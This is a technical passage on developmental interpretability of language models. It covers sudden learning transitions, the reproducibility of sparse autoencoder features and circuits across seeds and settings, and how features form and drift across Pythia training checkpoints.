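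This is good evidence that making induction possible is enough to cause the improvement, at least in small models. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints and no ablations. They also suggest that the network could be learning something more general at the same time, such as how to combine the work of different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. The mechanism may still change while the score stays steady afterwards, and some induction heads do later change their function.

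### Gradual parts and a sudden whole

Performance can jump suddenly even when no single component changes suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a small matching task. The network sees two labeled images, then a third image of the same kind as one of them, and has to give the matching label. Guessing at random among the five possible labels would be right 20 percent of the time. During the plateau, the network is right 50 percent of the time because it has learned to choose between the two labels it has just seen, but not how to match the images.

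After the loss dropped, all eight heads in the second layer behaved at least partly like induction heads. Removing any one except the strongest had almost no effect. Accuracy was about 98 percent without the strongest head, and also with only the strongest head. An auditor who removed one head at a time could conclude that none of them mattered much, although together they do the task. Singh and colleagues recommend also testing each head with the others removed. They found that each head could learn the task when it was the only active one in its layer throughout training, but the loss dropped later than with all eight, so the extra heads speed up learning even though the finished network does not need them all.

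Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp change to the combined effect of many heads that develop gradually. But a sum of slow, simultaneous rises is itself slow, so adding them up isn't enough to explain the change. Singh and colleagues identified three smaller circuits by holding chosen activations fixed throughout training. Each circuit develops smoothly, and their interaction may produce the sharp change. One of them copies the label to the output, a step researchers had often assumed was easy to learn.

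To see how interaction can do this, suppose the output depends on the product of three parts. When each part is at 10 percent of its final strength, the product is at 0.1 percent. At 50 percent each, the product is at 12.5 percent, and at 80 percent each, 51 percent. A researcher tracking the parts would see steady progress well before the output changed much. The two-weight network leaves its plateau for a similar reason. Singh and colleagues suggest that their plateau may also be a saddle.

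### Finding transitions under a smooth loss

Most changes in a language model are too small to see in its total loss, but splitting the loss into parts can reveal them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) introduced POLCA, which splits the loss both by example and by direction in weight space.

The method first finds the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature, adding new ones from checkpoints throughout training. For each example and direction, it then multiplies how fast the example's loss changes along that direction by how far the weights moved along it between two checkpoints. After a correction for curvature, the result estimates how much that movement changed the example's loss. Adding up these estimates over training gives one curve per example and direction. The method then groups examples whose curves have similar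 shapes, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Carrying a 1 to the next digit is a separate skill, but it doesn't stand out in the loss curves of individual digits. They compared several ways of grouping the digits. The last column counts groups whose average turning point came after step 1,000, when the total loss was already flat.

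| Basis for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

POLCA's best group isolates carrying almost perfectly. The late turning points are weaker evidence because Kangaslahti and colleagues define a turning point as the moment when a curve bends most sharply. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the number of turning points doesn't measure how sudden the changes were.

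The researchers also applied POLCA to a three-layer model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that fitted a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of commas that close a parenthetical phrase. The researchers chose the final labels by hand after seeing the groups, and they did not test which components produced each skill. POLCA is therefore better suited to suggesting when and where to look than to confirming a mechanism. It also needs checkpoints from throughout training, so someone with only the final model cannot use it.

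The local learning coefficient summarizes the network's state in a single number. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Take a minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ,

and λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby settings are almost as good.

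For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with two weights, the region is a small disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. In the earlier two-weight network, the loss near the solution depends only on the product of the weights, so the minima form a curve, uv = 1, along which the loss stays constant. The region is a strip around this curve with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

For large networks, researchers estimate λ by randomly sampling weights around a checkpoint. Barez and colleagues report that in transformers the estimate changes at the same time as known developments, including the specialization of attention heads. They regard this as the central empirical result of developmental interpretability, the study of how networks change during training. But the evidence is largely retrospective, as it is for most early-warning signs, and nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition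 before it happened.

It is less straightforward to use on a plateau because its definition assumes a local minimum, and a saddle point is not one. Even a clear change in the estimate doesn't show what the network has learned, so an auditor would still need other tools for that.

### Whether the jump is in the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the way researchers score a model can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model has an independent 50 percent chance of getting each token right, it answers 3 percent of questions correctly. At 70 percent per token it answers 17 percent correctly, and at 90 percent it answers 59 percent, so steady improvement on each token looks like a late jump in the score.

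If the jump comes only from the scoring, the early checkpoint already contains a weaker version of the ability, and a more sensitive score could detect it.

Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. The plateaus in this section are mostly in the loss, which has no threshold for counting an answer as correct. Chen and colleagues found that both of their jumps remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores. The jumps also remained when they plotted results against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps, so a sudden speedup in training does not explain them.

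Even when a sudden drop in the loss is real, the mechanism behind it may have formed gradually. In experiments by Gopalani and Hu and by Singh and colleagues, the internal changes were more gradual than the drop. An auditor scoring an ablation at an early checkpoint should therefore use the probability of the right answer, which can reveal small effects that accuracy hides. Even this measure can miss a part that has formed but still lacks what it needs to affect the answer, such as the grammatical heads in BERT before the model's grammar improved.

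## How much the tools disagree with themselves

When a researcher finds a feature at one checkpoint but not at another, the two runs of the tool might have differed even on the same network. Sparse autoencoders start training from their own random weights, and circuit discovery depends on the example inputs and on many settings. Before attributing a difference to the network's training, the researcher needs to know how much the results vary when the analysis is repeated on the same checkpoint.

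### Refitting a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has its own seed, separate from the seed of the network it is used on. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same activations in the same order and changing only the SAE's seed.

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so the features of the two SAEs first have to be matched. Each feature has encoder weights, which detect it in an activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features were shared. With nine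 SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

SAEs with larger dictionaries (lists of features) have a smaller fraction of their features in common. This fraction fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the Pythia SAEs more features, and it was only 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that could explain this trend. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few features from one fixed, very long list. They prove that, under some further conditions, an SAE too small for the whole list still recovers its most common features. SAEs of different sizes should then agree on common features, but the proof doesn't cover rare ones, which make up more of a large dictionary. In line with this, about 70 percent of the features in their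 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Their tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the rate may differ in the inner layers of a language model.

The match rate also depends on k, the number of features an SAE may use on each input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable across seeds at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256.

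The SAE also has to be trained on enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of features strictly matched after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE is ready for comparing features. If a researcher trains one checkpoint's SAE on less data than another's, the resulting difference in features can look like a change in the network.

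### What unmatched features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred. About 52 percent of features had a match in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent had a match in 5 percent or fewer. Longer training reduced the share of these rare features, but the share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

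The unstable features, those that rarely recurred, mattered less to the model. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature they removed. Even so, removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters.

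A feature can also go unmatched because two SAEs divide the same space differently. Suppose the first SAE has three features along perpendicular axes and the second has features along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These directions are also perpendicular and have length one, so both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between features from different sets is 0.67, so none of the three would match at a threshold of 0.7.

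Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. The shared space has an effective dimension of around 60 percent of the layer's. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably, so this is weaker evidence than the same agreement on a few directions would be.

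They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of recurring. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, although it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause. A researcher comparing checkpoints should compare the subspaces as well as the individual features, because the subspace may be unchanged even when the features don't match.

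### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A feature can be easy to interpret and still not be reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature's description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no matching feature.

A clear interpretation is not evidence that the network learned the feature, either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model read texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. They scored each description by how well the model could use it to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature.

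Scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but trained networks did better among the smallest models. Heap and colleagues ran a control in which a token received a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks score well because they still give each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find features that respond to single words, which are easy to describe.

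One of the random networks was Pythia's own checkpoint from step 0, so someone counting well-described features during training could find plenty before the network had learned anything. Heap and colleagues call for running the same analysis on randomized networks as a routine control, since only the part of a result that exceeds this baseline is evidence of learning. They tried two kinds of randomization, the original starting weights and new random weights with the same scale as the trained ones. The second kind often looked more like the trained model, so comparing with step 0 alone may be too easy a test.

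They also recommend measuring how abstract the features are. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Another useful check is to fit the SAE several times with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features in a randomly initialized GPT-2 did not recur across seeds, even though their descriptions could still score well.

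### Repeating circuit discovery

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studied how much circuits vary when the network stays the same. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge (a connection between two components) had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. For the fast approximations that researchers use on larger models, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Circuit discovery averages these effects over many inputs, so small changes in the averages can change which edges near the cutoff are in the circuit.

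Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of examples from the original set, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again with each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 shared edges. Overlap was higher, at 0.80, when they paraphrased the prompts.

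Changing the settings could have a much larger effect, with overlaps as low as 0.07. In one comparison, a 1-billion-weight Llama model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave one of 28, with three edges in common. Both circuits agreed with the full model on about 80 percent of inputs, so a researcher could not have used accuracy to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of examples.

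Two different circuits might still support the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this by reducing each circuit to a simple statement of whether the computation happens in early, middle or late layers and how many components take part. The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, which is to continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Mahale combined different search methods, ablations, scoring metrics and other settings, all taken from published work.

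The statements differed in 73 percent of the pairs of analyses. Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, 27 percent of pairs disagreed, compared with 42 percent for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain real information about the network, but two analysts making reasonable choices would still often disagree. The 27 percent average includes very large circuits, which all led to the same statement. Among circuits of 10 edges, 45 percent of pairs disagreed, compared with 73 percent for random circuits.

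Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a repeated sequence, and varied how common the tokens in the examples were. The edges differed between circuits for rare and common tokens, and also between repeated searches with the same kind of token. But circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

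These tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the same analysis then found circuits that differed in both function and structure.

Mahale rejects the idea that the GPT-2 circuits are versions of one mechanism, because different circuits were right on different examples. The circuits agreed barely more often than their accuracies would produce by chance. However, accuracy was as low as 51 percent at some circuit sizes, and inaccurate circuits can disagree because they describe the model poorly. Makou and colleagues also changed only the inputs to a single search method, whereas Mahale changed the method itself. Both results can be correct, so a change in edges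 between two checkpoints isn't evidence of a new mechanism until the researcher has tested each circuit's function.

### Methods built for stability

One response to this disagreement is to keep only the results that recur. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges found in most repetitions. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, used those that recurred most often to build a new SAE, and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

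Other methods build consistency into the fitting, and their success depends on how researchers measure consistency. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares ConSDL, a method designed for consistency, with an SAE variant called iSAE on Pythia-160M. In one setting, ConSDL scored 0.87 and iSAE 0.83 on one measure of agreement between seeds, but on another they scored 0.82 and 0.46. ConSDL's reconstruction was slightly worse.

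*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves a guarantee. Its method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs an existing search algorithm on what remains, and repeats this many times. Each run counts as one vote on whether a component belongs in the circuit. If neither side has a large enough majority, the method leaves the component undecided.

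The guarantee holds because replacing an example has no effect when its position is deleted. Suppose someone replaces five examples and each position is deleted with probability 0.9. All five are deleted 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the time, so the replacements can change a component's share of the votes by at most 41 percentage points. A component with 95 percent of the votes would still have at least 54 percent, a majority. With six replacements, its share could fall to 48 percent, so the guarantee covers at most five.

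In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. But the guarantee covers only a limited number of changes to the examples, and only the components on which the method reached a decision. It holds with high statistical confidence, because the method estimates the votes from a finite number of runs. It does not cover a different checkpoint, or a change in the search algorithm, ablation or metric, the three choices that account for much of the disagreement Mahale found. It also does not show that the circuit is correct, since an algorithm can make the same mistake on every subset.

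The method could still help compare checkpoints. If it certifies a component as part of the circuit at one checkpoint and as outside it at another, replacing a few examples can't explain the difference. If it makes no decision at one of them, the comparison is inconclusive.

### Following a feature through training

Comparing features across checkpoints is harder still, because the network's directions can turn and grow during training. A researcher who fits a separate SAE to each checkpoint has to match features between the SAEs, with all the variation described above. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints.

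Fitting an SAE to the final checkpoint and applying it to earlier ones avoids having to match features between SAEs, but it can miss features that were already there. Suppose a feature has strength 1 at both an early checkpoint and the final one, but its early direction is 60 degrees away from its final direction. Its early strength along the final direction is then 0.5, so an SAE that detects it only above 0.6 would miss it. Rescaling the early activations can help with features that are merely weak, but not with those whose direction has changed. A researcher can gauge how serious the problem is by fitting a new SAE to the early checkpoint and comparing how well the two SAEs reconstruct its activations.

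The logit lens has a similar problem because the matrix that converts activations into token scores also changes during training. He and colleagues gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. That checkpoint's own matrix gave the incorrect "is" a higher score than "are", but the matrix from the end of training gave "are" the higher score when applied to the same final activation. The first result reflects the model's output at step 1,000, while the second shows that the activation already held information that the later matrix could use.

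A crosscoder is designed for this situation, since it gives each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint. He and colleagues built a version that works on the rows of the output matrix instead of activations, and in it a feature can change direction during training while keeping the same index. But a crosscoder can also split one turning feature into two. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and a direction of length 1 at both an early and a late checkpoint, and that the crosscoder's training penalizes strength multiplied by the total length of a feature's directions. The crosscoder can represent it as a single feature or as two.

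| Solution | Length early | Length late | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1 | 1 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| Two features: the first | 1 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Two features: the second | 0 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well and each have a total penalty of 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. With the second solution, a researcher would report that one feature disappeared and a new one formed, when a single feature had only changed direction. A limit on the number of active features would favor the shared solution. Without that limit, the researcher can check whether the "old" and "new" features are active on the same inputs. If they are, they probably represent the same property.

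### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose a researcher fits one SAE at step 10,000 and another at step 20,000, and 45 percent of the features fail to match. The network may have replaced those features, but some of the mismatch may come from variation between SAE training runs. To check, the researcher fits a second SAE at each checkpoint with the same settings and amount of data but a new seed. The table shows two possible outcomes.

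| SAEs compared | Unmatched, case A | Unmatched, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Two at step 10,000 | 45% | 45% |
| Two at step 20,000 | 45% | 45% |
| One at each step | 45% | 60% |

In case A, refitting alone produces as much disagreement as 10,000 steps of training, so the researcher has not shown that the network changed. It may still have changed, for instance in features that the SAE captures unreliably.

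In case B, the share of features that match falls from 55 to 40 percent. If training affected stable and unstable features equally, about 27 percent of the features that would otherwise have matched no longer do. Some of these may only have changed direction, so the researcher would still need to compare the inputs that activate them.

Two SAEs per checkpoint are too few to show how much these percentages vary. With five per checkpoint, the researcher could divide the ten SAEs into two groups of five in 126 ways. If there were no real difference between the checkpoints, the division by checkpoint would have a 1 in 126 chance of giving more disagreement between groups than any other division.

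A claim about one feature needs a baseline for that feature. If the feature appears in 19 of 20 SAEs at the later checkpoint and in none of 20 at the earlier one, refitting is very unlikely to explain the difference. But a feature that appears in only 55 percent of SAEs would be missing from a single SAE at the earlier checkpoint 45 percent of the time, even if the network had not changed.

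## Features and circuits across the checkpoints of open language models

Most studies of how features and circuits develop during pretraining use the public checkpoints of the Pythia models. Each model has 154 checkpoints, taken at step 0, at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7 percent of the way through training. Researchers can use these checkpoints to see when a feature or circuit appears in a real language model and whether it lasts, although some of the differences between checkpoints will come from the interpretability tools.

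### How researchers follow a feature

To follow a feature through training, researchers need a rule for deciding when features at different checkpoints are the same. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted one crosscoder to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, each on a middle layer. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, usually on three checkpoints at a time. They chose checkpoints around large changes in grammatical accuracy or in the middle layer's activations.

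Two other groups trained a separate SAE for each checkpoint. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a method they call SAE-Track, which starts each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE so that a feature keeps its index. They applied it to Pythia and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained every SAE from scratch at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features that were active on the same tokens.

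Starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE biases the results toward continuity, because a feature that the new training hardly changes keeps its index and meaning. Xu and colleagues ran control experiments and concluded that this bias did not explain their results. When each SAE is trained from scratch, a feature can seem to disappear only because one SAE missed it.

### The order in which features appear

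Features for single words appear first. Ge and colleagues found many that were present at step 0, dropped and recovered at around step 128, and then slowly faded. Xu and colleagues also found single-word features from the start, while features for broader concepts formed later. The features present at the start are not evidence of learning, since even a random network gives each word a consistent vector.

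How many fading features a study finds can depend on which checkpoints it includes. He and colleagues classified the features in their crosscoder for Pythia-1B's output matrix by how each feature's strength changed across checkpoints. With the earliest checkpoints included, 24 percent of features faded early, compared with 0.02 percent when the crosscoder was fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onward.

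During the first few hundred steps, the loss falls quickly but few new features form. To find out what the model was learning, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens in ordinary text. The predictions soon matched both, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from these frequencies alone. Biderman and colleagues describe the same order in other work, where predictions first follow the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

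Most other features begin to form at about step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeated sequences and for the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Features for repeated sequences appear much later than the induction heads that process such sequences. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found induction heads in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. The two findings are compatible because Tigges and colleagues scored what attention heads do, while Ge and colleagues measured how strongly one middle layer represents the result. Researchers who date when a model "learned induction" need to specify which of these they mean.

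More complex features tend to appear later, but the tendency is weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so timing accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in ratings.

In the multilingual model BLOOM, some features first form separately for each language and later give way to shared ones. Bayazit and colleagues found that the checkpoint at 6 billion tokens had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English, while later checkpoints had features that responded to the same grammatical construction in several languages. They also compared the ten most important features for subject-verb agreement in each pair of languages. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion.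 A researcher with only the 55-billion-token checkpoint would have underestimated how many features these languages eventually share, even though the model already performed about as well as it would at the end. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages throughout.

It is less clear how suddenly features form. Ge and colleagues saw both sudden and gradual growth, while Xu and colleagues found that most features form gradually. For each feature, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activate it most at the end of training. At every checkpoint, they measured how similar the network's activations on those inputs were to one another, compared with its activations on random inputs. This measure relies on hindsight, as the progress measures for grokking do. It also tracks only how the activations cluster, so later layers could start using a feature suddenly even if its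 score rises smoothly.

Most features last once they form. Ge and colleagues report that most are present in more than 60 percent of their 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that first appears at step 1,000, which can be present in at most 21 checkpoints, or 66 percent.

### Directions settle after meanings

A feature can respond to the same texts throughout training while its direction changes. Ge and colleagues compared the directions of later-forming features across checkpoints and found that they turned sharply at about step 1,000, so that the directions before and after were almost perpendicular. After that the directions turned slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from shortly after step 1,000.

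The sharp turn may be an artefact of the method. Crosscoder training shrinks a feature's vector to almost nothing at checkpoints where the feature is absent, and the tiny vector that remains can point anywhere. In a layer with 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The result therefore doesn't distinguish a feature that turned from one that did not exist before step 1,000. It also can't show whether language models settle on a feature's direction while the feature is still very weak, as small linear networks do.

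The evidence for slow drift afterwards is stronger, because it was also found with a different method. Xu and colleagues report that a feature's direction often keeps moving after the texts that activate the feature have stopped changing, and that it fully settles only late in training.

Stecher and colleagues tested whether this drift matters. They took about 50 features that had lasted through most of training and, in the finished models, replaced each feature's direction with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M. (Loss is in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm, and an increase of 0.69 nats halves the typical probability of the right token.) Removing the features altogether raised the loss slightly less. The finished models could not use the early directions, although the features were already active on much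 the same tokens at step 1,000.

A probe trained at step 1,000 can fail on the finished model even if the information it was trained to detect is still there. A researcher should train a new probe on the finished model before concluding that the information has been lost.

He and colleagues found that Pythia's output matrix also changes early in training, mainly between steps 512 and 1,600. At step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's last layer classified sentence subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned faster, a similar gap between probe and output closed sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. Early in training, information can therefore be available inside a model before its answers reflect it, so dates based on those answers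 can be too late.

### Which features the model uses

Ge and colleagues tested whether features causally affect the model's output on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". They estimated each feature's contribution from its strength and the gradient of the score, then checked the estimates by ablation. Removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked features disrupted performance on the task, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. The same was true at checkpoints throughout training, and on tasks involving repeated sequences or identifying the right name in a sentence.

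Features for plural nouns became useful first, followed by features for phrases such as "near the desk" and for the ends of those phrases. Three of the later features were each the largest contributor at different checkpoints. A researcher who ablated only the leading feature at one checkpoint would therefore get a poor idea of which features matter at another. Ge and colleagues ranked features by their average contribution across all checkpoints, so their list may omit features that mattered only briefly.

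Bayazit and colleagues compared each feature's effect across three checkpoints. They used gradients to estimate this effect, which is how much the model's preference for the right verb changes when the feature is set to zero. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the sizes at all three. The table gives these shares for four features in Pythia-1B, where 1 billion tokens is about step 500 and 4 billion is about step 2,000.

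| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The early features depend on particular words or word pieces, while the later ones cover grammatical classes. The model's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90 percent at 4 billion and then stayed level. But some of its most important features had an effect almost only at 4 billion tokens, and others almost only at 286 billion. So stable accuracy is weak evidence that a model still solves a task the same way.

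The shares can exaggerate or hide a change. They count the size of a feature's effect but not its sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another appears to matter equally at both. The crosscoders were also trained with a kind of penalty that can split one feature in two when its direction changes, so some features that seemed specific to one checkpoint may also exist at others in a different direction.

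### About 50 long-lived features

Stecher and colleagues argue that two features can occupy similar positions in the finished network but differ in importance because one has been present since early in training. If so, a researcher with only the final checkpoint would lack information about which features matter.

In a study of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on four layers at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They called a feature a carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. By step 1,000, 73 percent of the carriers in Pythia-160M and 59 percent of those in Pythia-410M were present.

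The definition of a carrier accounts for some of this early start, because a feature has to appear by step 40,000 to be present at four of the six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues point out that stricter definitions raise the share of carriers already present at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M from 73 to 86 and then 100 percent. The strictest definition requires a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, including step 1,000, so its share has to be 100 percent. The number of carriers present at step 1,000 is 37 under all three definitions, and the share rises only because the total number of carriers falls.

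They also report that the rate at which new features appear falls about 40-fold within the first 1 percent of training. Their only checkpoints in that period are steps 0 and 1,000, so they must be comparing the first 1,000 steps with later, much longer intervals. Longer intervals can make the rate look lower even if the network never changes. If refitting the SAE produced the same number of unmatched features every time, the rate per step would be 40 times lower over 40,000 steps than over 1,000.

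This can't explain the whole fall, because the counts also drop. Stecher and colleagues count one birth for each token on which a new feature is active. In Pythia-160M, they counted 1.29 million births in the first 1,000 steps and 0.15 million in the next 9,000. The features at step 1,000 are very different from those of the random network, and later change is slower, but the figure of 40 is imprecise.

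### Whether a feature's history matters

Stecher and colleagues tested the carriers' importance by removing all of them from a model at once and comparing the increase in loss with that from removing similar numbers of other features. They arranged features in a hierarchy, in which a broad feature sits above narrower ones that are active on some of the same tokens. Roots have at least ten narrower features below them, and leaves have none. One comparison group contained features from the same layers and hierarchy level as the carriers, but with less stable histories. The other contained leaves that were active about as often as the carriers. The table shows the increase in loss in nats, with 95 percent intervals.

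| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Roots with less stable histories | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Comparing carriers with other roots is the real test of whether training history matters, because both groups have similar positions in the final network. In Pythia-160M their intervals overlap widely, and the difference of 0.33 nats could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.25 if the two estimates are independent. Stecher and colleagues scored both groups on the same 32 pieces of text, so comparing the groups piece by piece would be more sensitive.

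In Pythia-410M, the carriers clearly matter more than either comparison group. However, removing the leaves, which should matter least, harms the model more than removing the roots with less stable histories. Position in the hierarchy therefore predicts importance poorly in this model, so it is a doubtful basis for matching the groups. How often a feature is active may matter more, but Stecher and colleagues matched only the leaves to the carriers on activation frequency.

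This is a serious problem for the claim about history, because features that are active on many tokens are also much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the features with the broadest activity at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6 percent of those with the narrowest. SAEs also recover frequent features more reliably, so a root whose history looks unstable may have been in the network throughout but missing from some of the SAEs. Each SAE was trained on at most about 256,000 tokens, and another study found almost no strict matches even between SAEs trained on 5 million.

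Stecher and colleagues found the difference between carriers and other roots in Pythia-410M every time they repeated the analysis, including with more SAE training. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but frequency could still explain it. A better test would compare carriers with features that formed later but are equally strong, frequent and easy to recover at the final checkpoint.

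The carriers that affect the loss most are also the hardest to interpret. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 respond mainly to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and similar pieces. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which include features for framing a sentence or expressing cause, had no measurable effect. Selecting long-lived features for their clear meanings would therefore have left out the ones whose removal raised the loss.

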